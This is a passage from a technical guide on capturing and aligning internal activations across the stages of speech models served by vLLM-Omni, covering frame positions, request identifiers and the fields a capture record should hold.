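According to the proposal, adding audio to an existing request wasn't enough because vLLM-Omni at the time recomputed the whole context whenever a new segment arrived. A steering edit to three frames, for example, would be lost at the next segment, because recomputation would replace those frames' stored keys and values with unsteered ones. A capture hook would also record the whole earlier conversation again with each segment. The proposed solution keeps one cache for the whole session.

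vLLM-Omni has since gained an experimental full-duplex interface, but that doesn't mean it can run every full-duplex model. vLLM's *Supported Models* included MiniCPM-o 4.5 and both open Qwen omni models as of August 2026, but neither Moshi nor PersonaPlex. vLLM's *[New Model]: Add PersonaPlex (nvidia/personaplex-7b-v1) MVP support* (2026), an open request from February, plans to begin with turn-based speech and leave overlapping speech for later. A turn-based PersonaPlex would be no use for repeating Chang and colleagues' interruption experiment. For now, that kind of work needs Kyutai's or NVIDIA's own code.

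### Joining stages into one timeline

Suppose a researcher captures activations from the thinker, the talker and Code2Wav while the server handles 64 requests. To join them, the researcher needs each record to be labeled with the answer it belongs to and the part of that answer it covers.

Timestamps don't work for matching thinker activations to the resulting speech. In one of vLLM's benchmarks, Qwen3-Omni wrote 100 text tokens and spoke them, with one request at a time. By the reported averages, the thinker finished after about 0.9 seconds, while the whole run took 6.2 seconds and produced around 28 seconds of speech. Thinker activations for the last word would therefore have a much earlier timestamp than the sound of that word.

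vLLM-Omni's own keys provide a starting point. Each transfer has a key made from a request identifier, a stage number and a chunk number. Individual engines also use internal identifiers, so vLLM maps these to an external identifier that all the stages share. A hook inside a worker may have only the internal one and needs the same mapping. Comments in the code warn that if the external identifier is empty and the software doesn't fall back to the internal one, keys begin with "None" and different requests collide.

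The chunk number can't serve as a position because chunks vary in size. The talker normally sends 25 frames at a time, but it starts with a smaller chunk, whose size can depend on how busy the server is. If chunk $j$ contains $n_j$ new frames, chunk $c$ starts at frame

$$F_c=\sum_{j=0}^{c-1}n_j.$$

If the first chunk has 4 frames and later chunks have 25, chunk 3 (counting from 0) starts at frame 54, or 4.32 seconds. Assuming 25 frames throughout would put it at frame 75, or 6 seconds. The `initial_codec_chunk_frames` option fixes the size of the first chunk, but it's still better to save the actual frame numbers.

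A complete record would contain these fields:

| Field | Purpose |
|---|---|
| External request identifier | Joins the stages of one answer |
| Experimental condition and random seed | Separates repeated runs of the same prompt |
| Session, turn and interruption count | Places the answer in a longer conversation |
| Stage name and replica | Shows which process the capture came from |
| Module and codebook | Separates calls within one frame |
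| First and last token or frame | Gives the position, whatever the chunk size |
| Type of pass | Marks recomputed positions and vocoder context for removal |

The interruption count comes from the full-duplex proposal, where it's called an epoch. It goes up whenever the user interrupts, and the server then discards unfinished work with a lower count. Without the count, a researcher could analyse activations for speech that the user never heard.

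The replica field matters because a busy server may run two copies of the talker, and a hook in only one would miss the requests sent to the other. Stage names are safer than numbers because the numbering can differ between servers. SGLang's *Omni Model Usage* describes nine stages for Qwen3-Omni's speech mode, compared with three in vLLM-Omni.

The thinker's positions are text tokens, so aligning them with the audio takes one more step. A researcher studying what influenced the talker would match each text token to the frame in which the talker received its embedding. A researcher studying a spoken word would use a speech recognizer with word timestamps to match the token to the frames where the word is audible. The two alignments can differ by seconds because the talker receives text before it generates the corresponding audio.

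Before any analysis, it's worth checking that the saved frame ranges cover every frame exactly once and that the number of frames times 1,920 equals the waveform's sample count. If the waveform is short by 555 samples per chunk boundary, the likely cause is the streaming bug in Chen's list, and the audio after each boundary will come earlier in the waveform than its frame number implies.
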